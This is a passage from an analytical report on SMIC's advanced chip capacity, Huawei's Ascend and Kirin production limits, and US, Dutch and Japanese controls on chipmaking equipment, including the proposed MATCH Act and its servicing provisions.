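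Nikkei's figure covers the whole country and Patel and colleagues' covers only SMIC, so Nikkei's should be larger. Part of the explanation may be that Nikkei's sources were describing output, while Patel and colleagues estimate capacity. A factory can have machines installed for months before it qualifies them for production, and wafers take months to finish. Capacity also depends on the product, because chips that need more exposures take more machine time.

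Idle machines are a less likely explanation, because SMIC used 93.5% of its total capacity in 2025, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year*. However, SMIC does not publish a separate figure for its advanced lines.

Huawei's shipments provide a rough check on the capacity estimates. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is about 2.7 million a month over a little more than three years. At 321 good dies per wafer, Huawei needed an average of around 8,500 wafers a month. The figure would be lower if some of those products use chips from older processes, but the latest phone chip raises it because it has two stacked dies.

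The rest of SMIC's advanced capacity is available for AI chips and other customers. This is at most about 11,500 wafers a month based on Nikkei's figure, and it is 36,500 based on SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025.

### What SMIC's accounts add

SMIC breaks down its revenue by region, application and wafer size but not by node. SMIC (2026) reported capacity of 1,096,500 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, counted in 8-inch (200mm) equivalents. In SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), one 12-inch (300mm) wafer equals 2.25 of these units. So 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 12% of the company's capacity and 20,000 would be about 4%, and outsiders could not detect either amount from the total alone.

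Revenue offers a slightly better test. SMIC's 12-inch wafers brought in about $2.2 billion in that quarter. If each advanced wafer sold for $10,000, a price assumed only for illustration, 45,000 a month would account for 61% of that revenue and 20,000 for 27%. The 61% share looks high, given that SMIC attributes its growth to other products. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credits the strong third quarter to demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which AI systems need alongside their processors (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But SMIC has reasons not to draw attention to its work for Huawei, and the real price per wafer could be well below $10,000.

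Smartphone chips fell from 25.2% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 16.9% a year later, or from about $527 million to $480 million. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) puts the share at 14.3% for the third quarter. The category covers every kind of phone chip for every customer, so its revenue is an upper limit on what Huawei pays SMIC for Kirins, but it can't show whether SMIC made fewer of them.

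In the same quarter, SMIC's gross margin rose to 29.9% from 22.0% a year earlier, and it used 97.3% of its capacity. Foundries normally charge by the wafer. If Huawei pays that way, it bears the cost of faulty dies, so SMIC's margin could rise even if its advanced yields were poor.

SMIC's factories have little spare capacity. TrendForce relays a report that the company wants to hold utilisation at around 95% and keep the rest for research. SMIC spent $8.1 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to TrendForce, and expected to spend about the same in 2026. Neither figure is broken down by node.

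### Rival customers and other factories

Huawei has to share SMIC's advanced lines with other chip designers. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up to 300,000 of them its top models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. If each top model needs one 620mm² die and the yield is 20%, making 300,000 will take around 1,400 wafers a month, or twice as many with two dies each. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that MetaX, another designer, put its C600 into mass production in May 2026 on what the company describes as an entirely domestic process.

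Some of this demand could move to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong can now make 7nm-class chips and expects to run several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The chip designer Biren plans to use the line, and Huawei reportedly helped set it up. heise thinks it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. Several thousand wafers a month would be small compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity but substantial compared with Nikkei's lower one.

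The capacity of the factories linked to Huawei is harder to estimate. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that their combined production could exceed SMIC's by 2026. Nikkei gave a more modest account five months later, describing several such companies in southern China as preparing to make advanced chips. Among them, PengXinWei served as a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao was aiming for processes finer than 10nm. If these factories reach volume production, Huawei will need SMIC less. Until then, they may compete with SMIC for the same equipment.

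### Whether logic or memory limits Ascend

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its logic dies, and China makes little of it. Patel and colleagues argued that with enough memory Huawei could have made more than the 805,000 Ascends they forecast for 2025. They expected SMIC alone to produce enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Elsewhere in the article, they estimated that Huawei could have built a total of 1.175 million Ascends with unlimited HBM, so their estimates of the logic supply do not quite agree.

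A US official estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues consider that far too low, and Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is close to theirs, although Epoch AI takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis. The official may have counted only chips with logic made by SMIC. Huawei was still drawing on its stock of TSMC-made dies, so an estimate of SMIC's production could be much lower than Huawei's shipments. That would still leave a gap with Patel and colleagues' estimate, because they credit SMIC with enough dies for far more than 200,000 chips.

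For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to fall short of a million Ascends, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. The two hardly differ on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI has it supplying 240,000 chips, and the rest of its total comes from other memory:

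| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei partly avoided that problem by designing the 950PR for the stage when a model processes the prompt, which depends more on computing power than on memory speed. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

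Epoch AI assumes that memory limits production, and notes that its projections from Chinese HBM become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first. The yield model allows a rough test of that assumption. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million dies of 400mm². At 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to run about 3,600 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 5,000 if SMIC made all their dies, though some will come from the TSMC stock. With a 20% loss in packaging, a rate Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends, the total rises to just under 11,000 wafers a month.

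Adding 8,500 wafers for phones brings the total to a little over 19,000 a month. That is about a third of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026, so by their estimate memory is clearly the limit. But it is almost exactly the maximum that Nikkei's sources gave for all of China, and it doesn't include wafers for Cambricon or anyone else. By that estimate Huawei would be short of both memory and logic, and a lower yield on N+3 would make logic the tighter limit. If only 10% of the 950's dies worked, those chips alone would need about 12,500 wafers a month before packaging losses.

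Huawei's and Beijing's choices suggest that memory is scarcer than logic dies. Huawei is making half of its 2026 Ascends in a version with slower memory, which would make little sense if logic dies were the scarcer part. Patel and colleagues also report that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

The shortage could still shift to logic as Chinese HBM production grows. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026. At the 18% yield in their model, those chips would take nearly 60,000 wafers a month. That is all the advanced capacity they forecast for SMIC, so none would be left for phones. Huawei's smaller dies ease the problem, but the company has brought forward its next Ascend, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, and that chip will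 need N+3 wafers too.

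## The record on tools: US, Dutch and Japanese restrictions

SMIC can supply those wafers only if it can buy enough machines and keep them running. Five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP that drew on the companies' own sales data. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. SMIC's supply of tools therefore depends on three governments, which have seldom restricted the same tools at the same time.

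### SMIC on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), bases the decision on China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to the armed forces, and on evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry.

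SMIC's suppliers now needed export licences, but these were fairly easy to get. The bureau would apply a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would review everything else case by case. For 60 of the 77 entities in the same notice, the presumption of denial covered every item.

Few of the tools that SMIC uses for 7nm-class chips are unique to advanced nodes. An immersion DUV machine that prints 28nm chips can also print the mandrels for a 7nm one, and factories use many of the same etching and deposition tools for both. EUV machines do fit the wording, but SMIC could not get those anyway. *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography* describes the EUV ban as American. Washington did press for it, but ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government, which has withheld it since 2019.

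The bureau approved 85% of the licence applications it decided from two toolmakers. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its listed affiliates, and the bureau approved 110 and denied 22. Over nearly the same period, the other made 66 applications, of which the bureau approved 39 and denied five. The rest were pending or returned without a decision. The House Select Committee on the CCP did not learn which items the licences covered. It thinks they were very likely not advanced tools, but ordinary tools can still be used on a 7nm line.

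### How the three governments tightened their rules

From 2022 the United States and its allies added controls in stages.

| In force from | Government | What came under licence | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | American tools and services for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16/14nm or below | Most Dutch and Japanese tools and services |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including some for lithography, etching and deposition | Equipment outside those types |
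| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| November 2023 | US | The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced Chinese factories | The same machines for other Chinese factories |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, now under Dutch licence | In practice, sales to most other Chinese factories |
| December 2024 | US | More tools made outside the United States | Tools from 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands |

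The October 2022 rules changed the test that had made SMIC's listing so mild. American suppliers now needed a licence to send any item to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, even an item that older factories also used. Americans also needed a licence to support advanced production, including to service machines already in the factory. A separate provision covered tools used only for advanced production, wherever in China they were going.

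ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue most of their business because their governments had not yet acted. When the Dutch government later imposed restrictions, it set the threshold at an overlay error (misalignment between masks) of 1.5nm. The NXT:1980i falls just outside that limit, but the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that it can make 7nm chips.

The United States brought the NXT:1980i under its own export controls in November 2023, but only for particular factories, such as SMIC South's 7nm lines. The Netherlands took over the licensing the following year. Most Chinese buyers could still get the older immersion machines, according to TrendForce. A 28nm factory could legally order a machine that would also be useful on a 7nm line.

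In December 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had issued similar country-wide controls. Japanese and Dutch controls on individual buyers remained looser than the American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports no substantive change to the US equipment rules since then.

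### What China bought before the rules caught up

The Dutch government began requiring export licenses for immersion machines eleven months after the US rules of October 2022. It let ASML ship some of the newly controlled models until the end of 2023, but revoked part of that permission shortly before the deadline. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* recounts the revocation but wrongly calls the machines EUV. Chinese buyers took advantage of these delays, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023. SemiWiki attributes that share to stockpiling beyond what Chinese factories needed at the time.

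The mix of machines China ordered changed with the rules. Its orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, while those for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. China's share of ASML's immersion sales, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's output at about 130 machines a year. If that figure holds for 2024, roughly 90 immersion machines went to China that year.

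These sales figures don't show where a machine ended up or what it makes. Chinese buyers said they wanted the NXT:1980i for older nodes, and many probably did. But a buyer can move a machine to another factory or use it for denser chips than declared. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7nm chips to DUV machines bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions.

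In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold these companies $786 million, 56% less than two years earlier. Those totals include sales to memory makers and other foundries, so they do not measure SMIC's purchases alone. SMIC's Beijing subsidiary was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. The committee did not allege that any of the sales broke the law.

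China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. It was 36% in 2024, and *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) gives an expected share of about 20% for 2026. The fall is hard to interpret because AI demand has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, and ASML's chief executive still described Chinese demand as strong in October 2026.

SMIC may already have enough lithography machines for some years of growth. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, counts 343 DUV machines that China uses for advanced chipmaking, presumably including those in memory factories. If each advanced wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and each machine completes 100,000 a month, about half its rated speed, SMIC would need 30 machines to make 60,000 wafers a month, the higher of the capacity estimates for 2026. With twice as many exposures per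 wafer and half the speed, it would need 120. Both inputs are assumptions, and SMIC owns only part of the national fleet, but a ban on new sales alone would probably take years to reduce its output.

The controls may still have slowed SMIC's expansion. The committee credits them with limiting growth in China's advanced logic capacity, but estimates of that capacity differ too much to measure the effect. A shortage of any kind of tool, not only lithography machines, would hold up the whole production line.

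### Servicing the machines already in China

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. American toolmakers need a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan allow their companies to provide this servicing, even for models they would no longer allow those companies to sell to China.

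ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. The bureau had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed. The repairs may have continued anyway, because ASML does not need US permission for most of what it sends from the Netherlands.

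### China's own lithography machines

China planned to replace foreign lithography machines well before it lost access to the most advanced ones. A 2015 state roadmap aimed for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

China's first home-grown immersion machines have reached low-volume production. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. Five machines are less than 4% of ASML's annual output, although the report calls this mass production.

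Aishengna took in engineers from two earlier lithography companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. According to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce, SMIC had already tested a Yuliangsheng machine designed for 28nm chips, using multipatterning to make 7nm-class ones. The report's sources thought the machine could in theory make 5nm chips, but at much lower yields.

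A successful test shows that a machine can print the pattern, but a factory needs it to do so accurately on thousands of wafers. JP Morgan's analysts made this point when the news broke, saying that volume production depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. At the end of October 2026, Chiu still described the Chinese machines as not ready for production.

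China's EUV machine is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, under a state programme that Huawei coordinates, according to Particle.news' *China Assembles EUV Chipmaking Prototype in Shenzhen, Reuters Reports*. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly with old ASML components from secondary markets. It generates EUV light but had produced no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but many experts expect them in 2030. In July 2026, Reuters still described it as years from production.

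### The MATCH Act

A bill now before the US Congress would remove much of the difference between American and allied rules. Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and the House has its own version. The Senate text sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and factories it covers.
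2. Allied countries that make such equipment have 150 days to match the US controls. The departments can extend this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
3. If an ally still has not matched them, the Commerce Department imposes US controls on that country's equipment and requires a licence to service machines in the listed Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing it.

The bill would give Washington jurisdiction over foreign-made items with any American content, or with chips presumably made using American technology. That definition would cover nearly all modern machines. Foreign companies that already own factories in China could still receive equipment there.

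*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, summarizes a bill that would bar anyone from selling certain machines to China, including immersion DUV machines. The bill would also cover every factory of SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries, so SMIC could no longer get a machine by ordering it for an older production line. Lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on one class of etching tool but kept the core of the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

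The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. In November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are also at stake. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that European controls worked and that there was no leakage. His assurance does not address the main complaint of the bill's American supporters, which is about sales and servicing that European law allows.

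The bill has nevertheless advanced. In July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

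Negotiators have softened the servicing clause. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how freely the Commerce Department gave permission. SMIC has been subject to a licence requirement since 2020, and the department approved most of the applications it decided.

### Whether a servicing ban would reduce SMIC's output

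Supporters of a ban expect a large effect. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that the bill could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If ASML left, SMIC could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace, although Chinese companies make some of them. For example, the light-source lasers in DUV machines now come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, but Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether the bill would let Cymer and Gigaphoton keep delivering. The Senate text looks broad enough to stop them, but much would depend on enforcement.

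Other parts have no obvious Chinese source. ASML relies on one German company, Zeiss, for its lenses and mirrors, and Chinese toolmakers have nothing of similar quality. SMIC could strip spare machines for parts for a while, and China's stockpile gives it more of them. A complete stop within a year is therefore unlikely, but SMIC would have fewer working machines each year unless Chinese suppliers caught up.

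The two sides also disagree about how a ban would affect those suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that Beijing already prioritizes this work and that its toolmakers may be unable to use more money. Chiu argues that foreign servicing itself helps China's machines improve. Dassen's argument has some merit, because SMIC would have more reason to accept an inferior Chinese machine if it could not maintain a Dutch one. But even the 20 machines planned for 2027 would replace only a small part of the fleet.

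A ban might lower SMIC's yields before it stopped any machines. A poorly calibrated machine can still print, but its overlay errors grow, and multipatterning tolerates errors of only a few nanometres. The lost yield would not appear in export records or ASML's accounts. Outsiders might notice only when Huawei shipped fewer chips, which a memory shortage could also cause.
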